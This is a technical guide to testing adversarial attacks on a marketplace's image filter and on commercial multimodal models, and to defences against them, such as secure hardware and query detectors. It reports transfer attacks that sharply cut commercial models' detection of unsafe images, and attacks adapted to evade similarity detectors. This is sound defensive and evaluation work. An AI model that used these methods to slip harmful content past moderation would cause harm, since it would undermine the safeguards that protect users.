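Attacks through an interface have a lower success rate only while the attacker doesn't know the preprocessing. In *Preprocessors Matter!*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) found that a single step such as resizing or compression could mean that label-only attacks needed changes up to seven times larger. They then identified the step a service used, often with only a few hundred queries, and adjusted the attack to it. It then worked as well as an attack on the model without preprocessing.

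When a service cropped images from 256 to 224 pixels across, one attack needed an average change of 4.2 (in ℓ2 distance) instead of 3.6, because some of its changes were in the border that the service removed before running the model. When the attack left the border unchanged, the average returned to 3.6.

A marketplace seller would need six accounts to make three hundred queries, but would have to do this only once and could share the answer. Services that reply in words can reveal the same information. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes placing marks near the edges of an image and asking a vision-language model whether they are visible, which shows whether the service crops the image. The tester should therefore list the preprocessing in every knowledge level and run the query attacks with and without that knowledge to measure how much the leak helps an attacker.

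Transfer attacks may lose less of their effectiveness when run through an interface. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reports success rates above 90% on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, with only two queries per image.

### Commercial models attacked from public encoders

Recent work on multimodal models, which take both images and text, shows how much an attacker can do without a leak. Many of these models use an encoder to turn an image into features for a language model. Several good encoders, including versions of CLIP, are public. The attacker alters a photograph until the public encoders give it features close to those of a different picture, then sends it to a commercial model whose encoder is secret.

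The table gives average success rates from three 2026 studies: *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues), *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues), and *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues). Each study used 1,000 image pairs and a budget of 16/255.

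| Study | Public models used as surrogates | Commercial targets | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Three versions of CLIP | Six | 59.9% |
| Nie and colleagues | Three versions of CLIP | Ten | 77.1% |
| Jia and colleagues, main test | Three versions of CLIP and two other models | Six | 75.0% |
| Jia and colleagues, August 2026 | The same five | Five newer models | 66.7% |

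The newer models in the last row included GPT-5.6-Sol (61.4%), Claude Opus 5 (75.6%) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (81.2%).

These are targeted attacks. The commercial model described both the altered photograph and the picture the attacker was imitating, and another language model scored how similar the two descriptions were. The researchers counted a score of about 0.5 or more out of 1 as a success. The success rates therefore depend partly on the scoring model and the threshold.

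A content-moderation test by Nie and colleagues is closer to the marketplace's problem. They asked two models whether images contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. The attack reduced the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. More reasoning did not reliably help against the image-description attack either. On GPT-5.5, that attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high-effort reasoning.

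*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows altered images misleading GPT, Gemini and Claude in their ordinary browser versions. All three described a pizza in terms of elephants. The examples show that such images can still work after a real upload, but they are a handful of selected cases, so they don't establish a success rate.

#### How the baseline moves

An outdated or carelessly built baseline makes a leak look more valuable than it is. Nie and colleagues' attack fooled ten models 77.1% of the time, while two earlier attacks with the same three encoders and the same budget averaged 36.2% and 44.0%. If a leak brought success to 85%, it would appear to add 49 points over the weakest baseline and 8 points over the strongest.

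The number of surrogates matters as much. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three encoders with one, the attack's success rate fell from 44.5% to 6% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6.

Success rates also depend on the target and the set-up. Li, Zhao and colleagues reported in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* that a method called M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In the three 2026 studies, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 ranged from 21.9% to 29.1%. Its successor, M-Attack-V2, scored 37.9%, 38.3% and 46.5% on the same model across those studies. One team had switched off part of the method, and another had given it different surrogates. A tester should rerun the baseline in the same week and with the same code as the leak tests, rather than copy its success rate from a paper.

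Sample size can also affect the results. The attack by Jia and colleagues averaged 85.5% on 100 image pairs and 75.0% on 1,000. The smaller sample was probably easier, since the two rival methods also fell by about 10 points. Without that comparison, a reader would first suspect the tuning, because Jia and colleagues had chosen the attack's settings on 100 pairs.

The success rate also depends on the size of the change allowed. In the study by Nie and colleagues, the success rate on six commercial models was 47.7% with a budget of 8/255, 67.3% with 12/255 and 81.4% with 16/255. A leak can therefore raise the success rate most at the smallest budget. At the largest, an outsider already succeeds 81.4% of the time, so a leak can add at most 18.6 points.

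None of these studies attacked a fine-tuned ResNet-50 with two outputs, so their rates do not apply to the marketplace's filter. The method still belongs in its baseline because any seller can download the same encoders.

### Equal time for every attack

Researchers often compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps, but an attacker cares more about how long the attack takes. Suya and colleagues found that comparing attacks by time instead of steps can reverse their ranking. After 100 steps each, the MIDI-FGSM attack did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM. It ran almost twice as fast, however, so it did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images. Given enough steps, its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%.

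In the same experiments, success on the surrogate reached 100% almost at once, while success on the target continued to climb with more steps. Against an adversarially trained network, however, success on the target peaked after about ten steps, even though the surrogate's loss was still rising.

An attacker who cannot query the target cannot see that peak. To reproduce this limitation, the tester can choose the number of steps using a spare public model as the target, then run the attack on the filter with that number fixed. Every knowledge level should get the same amount of time for choosing settings and the same amount for running the attack. Otherwise, the tester's favourite attack will get more tuning, and the extra success will look like a gain from the leak.

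Suya and colleagues also advise including hard cases, such as small budgets and adversarially trained targets. If every attacker succeeds nearly every time, the test cannot distinguish between them.

### A white-box test adapted to the defence

In the white-box test, the attacker has the whole filter, including its preprocessing and any defence. The test shows how badly the filter could fail if everything leaked. It also provides a check on the other results, because an attacker who knows less should not do better.

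A sensible starting point is a standard group of attacks that includes PGD, at least one attack that uses only the model's outputs, and one that looks for the smallest successful change. AutoAttack, a widely used public suite, combines three gradient attacks with Square Attack. A fixed suite can still miss a weakness if the defence interferes with gradients.

Suppose the toy filter rounds each input to the nearest tenth before scoring it. A tiny change to either number usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A tester might wrongly conclude that rounding had made the filter robust. An adapted attack rounds the inputs when it computes the score but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient. It recovers the right directions and moves the banned item from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.54, 0.46). The filter rounds this to (0.50, 0.50),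 scores it −0.30 and lets the item through.

Dong and colleagues list this technique, known as BPDA, among the standard ways to attack defences that transform the input. If a defence makes random changes, the attacker can instead average the gradient over many random draws. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, random defences did better than others against query attacks because the model's answers varied from one query to the next. A black-box test alone could therefore make such a defence look stronger than it is.

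*MissClick* (2026) attacks models that locate buttons on a computer screen. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the success rate of its untargeted attack on one model from 75.07% to below 21%. The attack was not designed to withstand compression, and the paper warns that an adapted attack might do better. At the same JPEG quality, the success rate of the transfer attack by Jia and colleagues fell only from 85.5% to 80.3%, perhaps because they had prepared it on copies of each image with varied brightness and colour. The strongest of the six defences they tried still let 58.7% of the attacks through. None of these rates measures how well compression would work against an attacker who had planned for it.

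The marketplace's tester can start by running the white-box attack with a very large perturbation budget. If the attack still fails often, it is probably faulty, because a seller who could change the whole photograph should be able to get almost anything past the filter.

### A worked comparison

The figures below are invented. The marketplace's tester uses the same 1,000 photographs and the same budgets at four knowledge levels.

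| Knowledge level | Successes | Success rate, with 95% interval | Gain from leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 180 | 18% ± 2.4 points | None |
| Architecture | 260 | 26% ± 2.7 points | 8 points |
| Base model | 610 | 61% ± 3.0 points | 43 points |
| Full weights | 940 | 94% ± 1.5 points | 76 points |

Of the base model's 43 points, 8 were available from the architecture alone, and the public weights supplied the other 35.

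Each interval comes from the usual formula for a proportion:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Here, $\hat{p}$ is the observed success rate and $n$ is the number of photographs. For the base model, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 1,000), or 0.030, so the interval runs from 58% to 64%.

#### Why to compare photograph by photograph

Some photographs sit close to the filter's boundary and fall to almost any attack, while others resist them all. If the tester drew a new set for each knowledge level, one set might contain more easy photographs by chance. Using the same set removes that problem, and the calculation should take advantage of it. Suppose the 1,000 photographs divide like this:

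| | Architecture attack succeeds | Architecture attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| No-leak attack succeeds | 150 | 30 |
| No-leak attack fails | 110 | 710 |

The 860 photographs with the same result under both attacks say nothing about which attack is better. The gain comes from the other 140. If $b$ is the number that succeeded only with the leak and $c$ the number that succeeded only without it, the gain and its interval are:

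$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b$ = 110 and $c$ = 30, the gain is 8 ± 2.3 points. Treating the two results as coming from separate sets of photographs would widen the interval to 8 ± 3.6. With 200 photographs in the same proportions, the paired interval would be 8 ± 5.1 points, which still excludes zero. The unpaired interval would be 8 ± 8.1, so the tester could not rule out that the leak had made no difference.

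If attackers could submit each item twice, one who knows the architecture could run both attacks and fool the filter on 290 photographs instead of 260, adding the 30 in the top right cell. The no-leak attacker should then get two attempts as well.

#### What the interval leaves out

The interval accounts only for the uncertainty from the choice of photographs, so the tester should also report how much the success rate varied between training runs of the same surrogate.

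The formula also assumes that the photographs are independent. Attacks on ten photographs of one knife are likely to succeed or fail together, so 1,000 photographs of 100 knives provide much less information than photographs of 1,000 different items. When the test set has several photographs of each item, the tester can estimate the interval by repeatedly drawing items at random, each with all its photographs, and recalculating the gain.

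The interval also does not account for attacks that the tester did not try. A rate of 61% ± 3 describes the best attack in this test, and a future attack may do better.

### Turning gains into an expected success rate

A manager may ask how often attacks will succeed in practice. That depends on how likely the attacker is to know the leaked item. If $q$ is the chance that an attacker knows the base model, and nothing else has leaked, the expected success rate is:

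$$q \times 61\% + (1-q) \times 18\%$$

Expected success is 20.2% if the probability is 5% and 39.5% if it is 50%. It rises by 4.3 points for each extra 10 points of probability.

The success rates come from an experiment, but the probability that an attacker knows a given detail is mostly a judgement. Companies may never learn about some leaks, so a count of known incidents is likely to be too low. The probability also differs between attackers. Most sellers will never read a licence notice, but anyone determined to beat the filter probably will. A low estimate will quickly become wrong if one seller posts the model's name in a forum. Details also tend to leak together, since one exposed repository can reveal the base model, the training script and a configuration file.

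Even with a good estimate of how many sellers know the base model, few would see a success rate of 39.5%, because those who know it would succeed 61% of the time and the rest 18%. The tester should report both rates and let readers supply their own estimate of how likely a seller is to know the base model. The marketplace's licence notice is already public, so 61% is the safer figure for planning.

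### Signs that a test has gone wrong

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Success falls when the attacker knows more | The better-informed attack is badly tuned | Give that attacker every attack from the lower level as well |
| Successes continue right up to the query limit | The cap decides the result | Plot success against queries; test a higher cap |
| Unaltered photographs get new verdicts partway through | The service changed during the test | Resubmit a fixed set of photographs at intervals; rerun the affected tests |
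| An unrelated surrogate works almost as well as the full weights | It may share weights with the target | Trace its origin and compare its weights with the filter's, layer by layer |
| Every attacker succeeds nearly every time | The budget is too generous | Reduce the perturbation budget |
| The white-box attack does worse than a transfer attack | The defence is blocking gradients | Adapt the attack to the defence |
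| Success disappears after the tester saves and uploads the image | The code made its changes after encoding or resizing | Count only results from the uploaded file |

Shared weights are easy to miss because two public models with different names may come from the same base model. If the control surrogate and the filter share a base model, the no-leak attacker already has the leaked item, and the measured gain from the leak will be too small.

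Changes to the service can bias the results in either direction. If the tester runs all the no-leak attacks on Monday and all the base-model attacks on Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of the leak. Alternating between knowledge levels after each batch of photographs spreads the effect of an update more evenly. The owner can also test a frozen copy of the whole service, including its preprocessing, and use the live version only to confirm the main results.

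### Reporting checklist

A report should give enough detail for another tester to repeat the comparison:

- the target's version, the test dates and any changes to the service during the test;
- the exact knowledge level for each attacker, including preprocessing, defences and the number of accounts;
- the evidence for each leak, with hypothetical leaks marked as such;
- how many inputs the tester used, how they were chosen and how many the model got wrong before the attack;
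- the attacker's aim, and who or what judged success;
- the perturbation budgets and how the tester measured distance;
- the query limit, the queries used, and whether the total includes any used to train a surrogate or identify the preprocessing;
- every attack tried, its computing time, and the inputs used to tune it;
- each surrogate's origin, architecture, training data and number of training runs;
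- where in the process the code altered the input, and whether the result survived a real upload;
- the success rate at each knowledge level, with paired gains and their intervals;
- the white-box result and how the tester adapted the attack to the defence;
- any probabilities used to calculate expected success, with the reasons for them;
- failed or inconclusive tests, including those that the tester stopped early.

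## Designing a service that can tolerate leaks

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Many security engineers apply the same principle to machine learning and count only the robustness that remains after full disclosure. Under this principle, the marketplace would plan for the white-box attack's 94% success rate in the worked comparison and disregard the 18% rate without a leak.

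The objection is that current models have little robustness against an attacker who knows everything about them. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model was wrong half the time against an attacker who had its weights, but nearly as accurate as usual against one who had only an ordinarily trained copy. An owner who published the weights would lose that extra protection. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023) makes a similar point about open models. The attacks it reviews are all possible to some extent without full access, but harder.

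Kerckhoffs could demand so much of a cipher because a key is an unusually good secret. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and its owner can replace it in seconds, after which the old key can't decrypt new messages. The name of a base model is a much weaker secret. A seller with ten candidates can test all ten, and the marketplace can't switch to a different base model without building a new filter. The fine-tuned weights fall in between. Nobody can guess them, but replacing them takes a training run, and the new weights may share many of the old ones' weaknesses.

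Secrecy is therefore useful for delaying attacks, especially when the owner can quickly replace the secret items. It is a poor reason to deploy a model whose failures under white-box attack would be intolerable, because the owner may not learn when the delay has ended.

### Adversarial training and its costs

Adversarial training comes closest to satisfying Kerckhoffs's principle because it doesn't depend on secrecy. An ordinary network can fail on every image in a white-box attack, as ResNet-18 did in the *DeepSteal* tests. An adversarially trained network that is right half the time is therefore a large improvement, though still far from reliable. The protection also applies mainly to the kind and size of change used in training.

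Adversarial training makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Song, Shokri and Mittal compare two CIFAR-10 classifiers. The adversarially trained one classified 87% of unaltered test images correctly, while the one trained without it classified 95% correctly. If the marketplace's filter lost as much accuracy, it would make 800 more mistakes in every 10,000 ordinary photographs. Training also takes longer, because with seven PGD steps per image, each training step needs about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

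Adversarial training also weakens privacy. It teaches a model to give the same answer everywhere in a small region around each training example, so each example has more influence on the finished model. The robust classifier was right on 99% of its training images and 87% of new ones, a gap of 12 points. The undefended classifier had a gap of 5 points. A larger gap makes it easier to work out whether a particular image was in the training set.

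All six defences that Song and colleagues tested increased this risk. They measured it as the attacker's advantage, which is twice the difference between the attacker's accuracy and the 50% that guessing would give. The advantage was up to 4.5 times as large on a set of faces, 3.5 times on CIFAR-10 and twice on pictures of clothing. For example, an attacker with 55% accuracy would reach 72.5% if the advantage became 4.5 times as large.

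Liu and colleagues later found that adversarial examples help an attacker identify training images. This supports part of the explanation, but they didn't compare robust training with ordinary training. Before adopting the defence, the marketplace should run the same membership test on both versions of its filter. If its private photographs show customers' homes or faces, the extra exposure may matter more than a few points of robustness.

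### Choosing the base model and how to tune it

Choosing the base model early requires nothing extra of the engineers, and the choice is hard to reverse later. They can prepare attacks on each candidate model, fine-tune the model for the task and measure how many of the attacks still work. Gangwal and Sharma's attack success rates varied so widely between tasks that a figure from a different task is a poor guide.

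Retraining every layer helps against attacks that use surrogate models, but much less against the attack that Arakelyan and colleagues aimed directly at the base model's features. Retraining every layer also takes more computing power. Prolonged tuning can make a model less robust, so the engineers should make robustness one of the criteria for stopping training.

If a service uses a less popular base model, an attacker's list of candidates may not include it, and a lineage test will fail until someone adds it. Training a private base model avoids this problem, but few firms can afford to. Tan and colleagues' method of secretly rescaling the public weights before fine-tuning costs less, though it too fails if the altered weights leak.

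### Returning less information

Returning labels instead of scores is one of the easiest changes a service can make. Suya and colleagues' targeted tests showed that it can make query attacks far less successful. It also prevents a partner from solving directly for the last layer of the marketplace's model.

Many products need to show only the model's final answer. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) checked 24 popular Android apps that run models on the phone for tasks such as face recognition and document scanning. All 24 showed only the final answer.

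The marketplace's twelve partners may have a use for scores, such as deciding which photographs a person should check. The marketplace could give them three bands (clear, doubtful and prohibited) instead of scores with six decimal places. The bands would still reveal more than a label, since an attacker can see when a change moves a photograph from "prohibited" to "doubtful". None of this stops a transfer attack, which may need only one upload and no score.

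### Keeping other customers away

If the marketplace rents a whole server, other tenants no longer share the filter's GPU or host memory, so they can't use the timing, power and temperature readings described in the audit. The marketplace then pays for any capacity it doesn't use. If it has to share a server, it can at least ask the provider to disable the sensor readings, as NVIDIA recommends for sensitive settings.

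Outsiders can still attack a model on a private server. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes attackers who never share the victim's GPU. One reaches its memory from another host over the management network, and another uses a GPU on the same high-speed connection. A third has physical access and attaches a device that records traffic between the processor and the GPU. An isolation agreement should therefore cover the networks and the people who can enter the data centre, as well as the server.

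### Spotting a search in progress

An attacker who refines a photograph through queries usually sends many versions that differ only slightly. A service can record uploads and flag any that are too similar to earlier ones. *Blacklight*, a 2022 defence for image classifiers, does this by comparing compact fingerprints of the uploads instead of the full images.

A detector that flags similar uploads can act too late, as the earlier search against the toy filter shows. The seller uploaded (0.50, 0.50), then (0.55, 0.45), then (0.575, 0.425). The first two differ by 0.05 in each number and the last two by 0.025. A detector that flags differences below 0.03 would catch the third upload, but by then the seller would already have a working input from the second.

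Attackers can also adapt. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023) modifies standard attacks so that they first send test queries to learn how similar two images must be before the service flags them. The attacks then make later queries just different enough to avoid being flagged. The standard versions had almost never worked against *Blacklight* and similar defences, but the modified ones succeeded almost every time on several datasets.

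Honest sellers on the marketplace often upload several pictures of one item, so a strict threshold would flag many of them, while a loose one could miss a patient attacker. The detector also needs to compare uploads across accounts, because ten sellers can split one search among themselves. It can still slow careless attackers and alert engineers to their attempts, but it won't detect a photograph that a seller prepared entirely on a surrogate model.

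### Why splitting a model across protected hardware failed

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a chip that keeps its code and data secret from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Putting a whole network inside one would hide every weight, but most TEEs run on ordinary processors, and Zhang and colleagues cite a slowdown of up to 50 times. Several teams therefore kept the part they considered sensitive in the TEE and ran the rest on an unprotected GPU. They expected an attacker who could read the part on the GPU to do little better than one who could only query the service.

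Zhang and colleagues tested that expectation against an attacker who can also download public models. The attacker starts with a public network of the same or an equivalent architecture, copies in the exposed private weights, and keeps the public weights wherever the TEE hides the private ones. The attacker then queries the service for labels and trains the combined model on them, using fewer queries than 1% of the size of the training set.

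The table gives the paper's results for five published systems, for no protection, for full protection and for its own design, TEESlice. The third column compares the accuracy of the stolen copy with that of a copy made when the whole model is hidden, averaged over 12 combinations of network and dataset. The last column shows how often adversarial examples made on the copy fooled the original, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 of the pixel range. This column averages the published results for 20 combinations.

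| System | What the TEE holds | Accuracy of the stolen copy, relative to full protection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 times | 99.9% |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92 times | 99.7% |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 times | Unreliable |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 3.91 times | 88.3% |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 3.76 times | 97.3% |
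| ShadowNet | The non-linear steps, with the other layers disguised | 4.28 times | 98.2% |
| TEESlice | All the privately trained parts | 1.23 times | 12.0% |
| Full protection | Everything | 1.00 times | 15.4% |

(The paper's attack success rates for Serdab repeat the figures from a different measurement, so they are probably a copying error.)

Magnitude's lower average doesn't show much protection either. It comes largely from two ResNet-34 tests in which attacks succeeded less than 9% of the time. In one of them, the stolen copy was only 14.31% accurate on a task with ten classes, which suggests the copy's training went wrong. Against a VGG-19 network protected the same way, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time.

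#### How public weights fill the gaps

The designers had trained the whole network on private data before dividing it. This changed weights throughout the network, so any part sent to the GPU contained some of what the network had learned from that data. The public model was a good approximation of much of the rest.

If the TEE holds only the last layer, the attacker has the private version of everything before it and needs to learn only one small layer from the service's answers. Hiding the first layers doesn't work much better, because fine-tuning tends to change those least and the public copies are already close to the private ones. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could still build a copy with 93.94% accuracy when ResNet-18's first four layers were hidden. The original had 95.91% accuracy, and a copy made with every weight hidden had 19.88%.

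ShadowNet's disguise failed for a related reason. It adds random noise to each filter (a small group of weights that detects one pattern) and shuffles the filters' order. Some of the disguised filters share the same noise, so subtracting one from another cancels it. The attacker can recognise these pairs because the difference between them varies far less than the noise does. The attacker then restores the order by matching each recovered filter to the most similar one in the public model. Zhang and colleagues put more than 95% of the filters back in the right place.

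Moving enough of the network into the TEE would work, but it would remove most of the speed advantage. To make stealing as hard as it is under full protection, four of the systems needed 82% to 95% of the computation in the TEE on average. The right amount was also hard to predict, so the owner would have to repeat the attack on every new model to find it. For AlexNet, an older image network, hiding the last layers required all of the computation to be in the TEE on two datasets and 39.44% on the other two.

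### Separating the private part before training

TEESlice splits the model between the GPU and the TEE before training on private data. The owner puts an unmodified public model on the GPU and adds small trainable connections, called slices, between its layers. The owner trains only the slices on the private data and keeps them in the TEE, so an attacker who reads the GPU gets a model that was already public.

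The marketplace's filter already has a simple version of this structure, because its engineers froze the public ResNet-50 and retrained only the last layers. If those layers ran in a TEE, the exposed weights would contain nothing private. An earlier system, eNNclave, works in much the same way, but Zhang and colleagues measured an average accuracy loss of 34% when they applied it to their networks. Slices throughout the network give the owner more ways to adapt the public model.

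To keep the protected part small, training begins with many slices and gives each an importance score. The owner repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. The remaining slices and other protected steps accounted for less than 5% of the computation on average.

#### Computing on masked numbers

The GPU must process the private inputs without seeing them. TEESlice does this by adding a fresh random mask $r$ to the numbers $h$ before they leave the TEE, and keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime $p$:

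$$h_e = (h + r) \bmod p, \qquad g(h) = \left(g(h_e) - g(r)\right) \bmod p$$

Here $g$ is one of the public model's linear layers, which only multiply and add. The TEE can therefore subtract the mask's contribution, which the owner calculates in advance.

Suppose the GPU computes the toy filter's public feature, $3x_1 - 2x_2$, and the TEE performs the private last step, subtracting 0.8. In tenths, the banned item is (6, 4). With $p$ = 101 and a mask of (50, 99), the GPU receives (56, 2), since 4 + 99 = 103 leaves a remainder of 2. The GPU computes 3 × 56 − 2 × 2 = 164. The TEE then subtracts the mask's contribution, 150 − 198 = −48, to get 212, which leaves a remainder of 10, or 1.0 in the original units. It subtracts 0.8 and gets the correct score of 0.20. Anyone watching the GPU sees only (56, 2), which any input could have produced with the right mask.

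The masking doesn't work for non-linear steps, such as setting negative values to zero, so those also run in the TEE. A second technique lets the TEE check that the GPU's results are correct.

#### What TEESlice costs and leaves exposed

On a desktop computer, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images a second, compared with 1.55 to 7.67 for a model entirely inside the TEE. The average speed-up was 18.37 times, but one large network, VGG-16, raised that average considerably. The speed-up for the other two networks was between 6 and 13 times. An unprotected GPU was still 1.4 to 12 times faster than TEESlice. Most of the delay came from running the slices in the TEE and moving data in and out of it.

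Zhang and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy overall, but the ResNet-18 version's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.94% to 76.79%, well beyond the 1% tolerance. The design also assumes that the TEE is secure and leaves side-channel attacks to other defences.

The robustness result, a 12.0% attack success rate, needs more caution than the secrecy results because all the adversarial examples came from stolen copies, which were very inaccurate when the private weights were hidden. A seller who knows the base model could instead attack its features directly, without a stolen copy. TEESlice leaves that public model on the GPU, where the attacker can identify it. The service's owner should run the feature attack before concluding that hidden slices make the service hard to fool.

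*TEESlice*, an extended study by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), applies the design to large language models with LoRA, where the small file of added weights replaces the slices.

### Protecting or scrambling GPU memory

Some newer GPUs have a protected mode of their own, so the owner doesn't need to split the model. NVIDIA's H100 can keep the cloud provider's software from reading the GPU's memory and encrypt data travelling between the processor and the GPU. Before releasing the decryption key for the weights, the owner can use remote attestation, in which the hardware supplies proof that it is running the expected code.

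Jain and colleagues cite measurements of roughly 10–20% added delay, far below the 50-fold slowdown of older TEEs. Price is a bigger obstacle for some users. Li and colleagues report that an H100 cost about $30,000 in June 2024, more than 15 times the price of a consumer GPU without the feature. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) still lists the overhead for large language models as an open problem, so an owner should measure it on the actual service.

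The GPU's protected mode has gaps. Access controls guard the weights in the GPU's memory, but the weights aren't encrypted there, so someone with the right physical equipment might still read them. A model spread over several racks may also send data across connections that the protected mode doesn't cover. And a protected model returns the same answers as before, so the protection doesn't affect query or transfer attacks.

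#### CloakLM

CloakLM, from June 2026, is a software defence that can be used with or without protected GPUs. Serving programs normally store a model's weights in long, orderly blocks. An attacker who copies the raw memory can use that order to work out where each layer begins. CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and scatters their 2-megabyte pages around the GPU's memory. It also fills spare capacity on the link between the GPU and the processor with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data across it.

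The defence cut the share of memory in contiguous blocks from 91.41% to 2.38% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Jain and colleagues could reassemble up to 11 GB of an undefended model in about eight hours by trying different orders until the output was right, but with the defence they could not reassemble even a 64 MB model in that time. The extra traffic raised the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

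The added delay was small. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, and shuffling the pages took around 1.5 seconds per GPU. Once the model was running, its response time did not measurably increase.

Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". CloakLM offers no protection if the attacker controls the host or can read the map of where each page went. Their tests on the processor link used simulated traffic and a small image classifier. They gave their memory attacker the architecture and one correct answer, but the attack they describe doesn't compare the scattered pages with a public model. If the model is fine-tuned, each page might closely resemble the matching page of its base model, much as ShadowNet's filters resembled public ones, and comparing them could quickly restore the order. An owner who builds on public weights should try this comparison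 before relying on the eight-hour result.

### Whether to release the model openly

Publishing a model deliberately gives up secrecy in return for outside help. Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that open models let independent researchers look for faults, compare defences and adapt a model to new tasks with less data. They weigh these benefits against the risks to training data and the ease of preparing adversarial examples on a local copy. Open models can also carry backdoors that are hard for later users to find. They conclude that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, particularly for large language and image-generating models.

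That judgement is about the field as a whole, and they don't try to measure the balance. It is more convincing for a general base model than for the marketplace's filter, because thousands of developers can build on a public ResNet-50, whereas few people besides dishonest sellers have much use for the exact weights of a prohibited-goods filter. The marketplace could get most of the benefit of outside scrutiny by giving selected researchers access under contract. It could also publish its test methods and white-box results without the weights.

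A firm that releases its model should test every service built from it as white-box, or as "base model known" if it fine-tunes the model further. It cannot take the release back, because other people will have copies.

### What to do after a leak

The response depends on what the marketplace can replace and what the attacker keeps. The times in the table are rough estimates for a firm of this kind.

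| Leaked item | Time to replace it | What the attacker still has | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access key | Minutes | Anything already downloaded with it | The level for each item the key could reach |
| Preprocessing setting | Hours | A method for learning the new setting | Query attacks, with and without the new setting |
| Scores | Hours, by returning labels | Answers already collected, perhaps enough to rebuild the last layer | Scores exposed, together with base model known |
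| Fine-tuned weights | Days or weeks | The old filter, as a surrogate for the new one | Attacks prepared on the old weights; a new white-box test |
| Base model or architecture | Weeks or months | Attacks prepared on the old base model | Attacks from the old and new base models |
| Private photographs | Permanent loss | The photographs | Photographs leaked, against the retrained filter |

Engineers should first cancel the access key and preserve the logs, then work out every item the attacker could have reached. If one exposed repository holds several of these items, the tester needs to test them together.

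Retraining the filter after a theft gives less protection than changing a stolen key, because the stolen version is still an excellent surrogate if the replacement has the same base model, data and training method. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, attacks prepared on an independently trained copy caused more than two-thirds as many errors as attacks prepared on the model itself. The marketplace should change the base model or the tuning method along with the weights if it can, and test the replacement against attacks prepared on the stolen version before switching over.

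The marketplace also needs to decide what to do until a replacement filter is ready. Suppose dishonest sellers submit 100 altered photographs a week, and human moderators catch 80% of those the filter misses. At the success rates in the worked comparison, about 4 prohibited items a week would reach buyers with no leak, 12 if sellers knew the base model and 19 if they had the weights. If the marketplace had set a limit of 15 a week, it could keep using the filter after the base model leaked. After a theft of the weights, it should stop the filter from approving listings on its own until a replacement passes the tests.

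The limit should be much lower where a single failure could injure someone. The owner should set it before any leak, because there will be pressure to keep the service running during an incident. A fallback such as human review needs its own test, since moderators who normally check 100 photographs a day may not cope with 10,000.

### What official guidance and law require

NIST's voluntary 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes possible defences and their limits. A tester can use its terms to make a report easier to compare with others, but it sets no maximum attack success rate.

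The European Union's AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, and their instructions must state how accurate they are (European Commission, *Article 15*). The systems must also resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the owner's measures must prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and tampering with training data or pre-trained components. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness.

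These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, an unofficial copy of the amended law, the article applies from:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as some systems for recruitment and law enforcement;
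- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, also gives the 2027 date for Annex III systems in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Older guides that give August 2026 are out of date.

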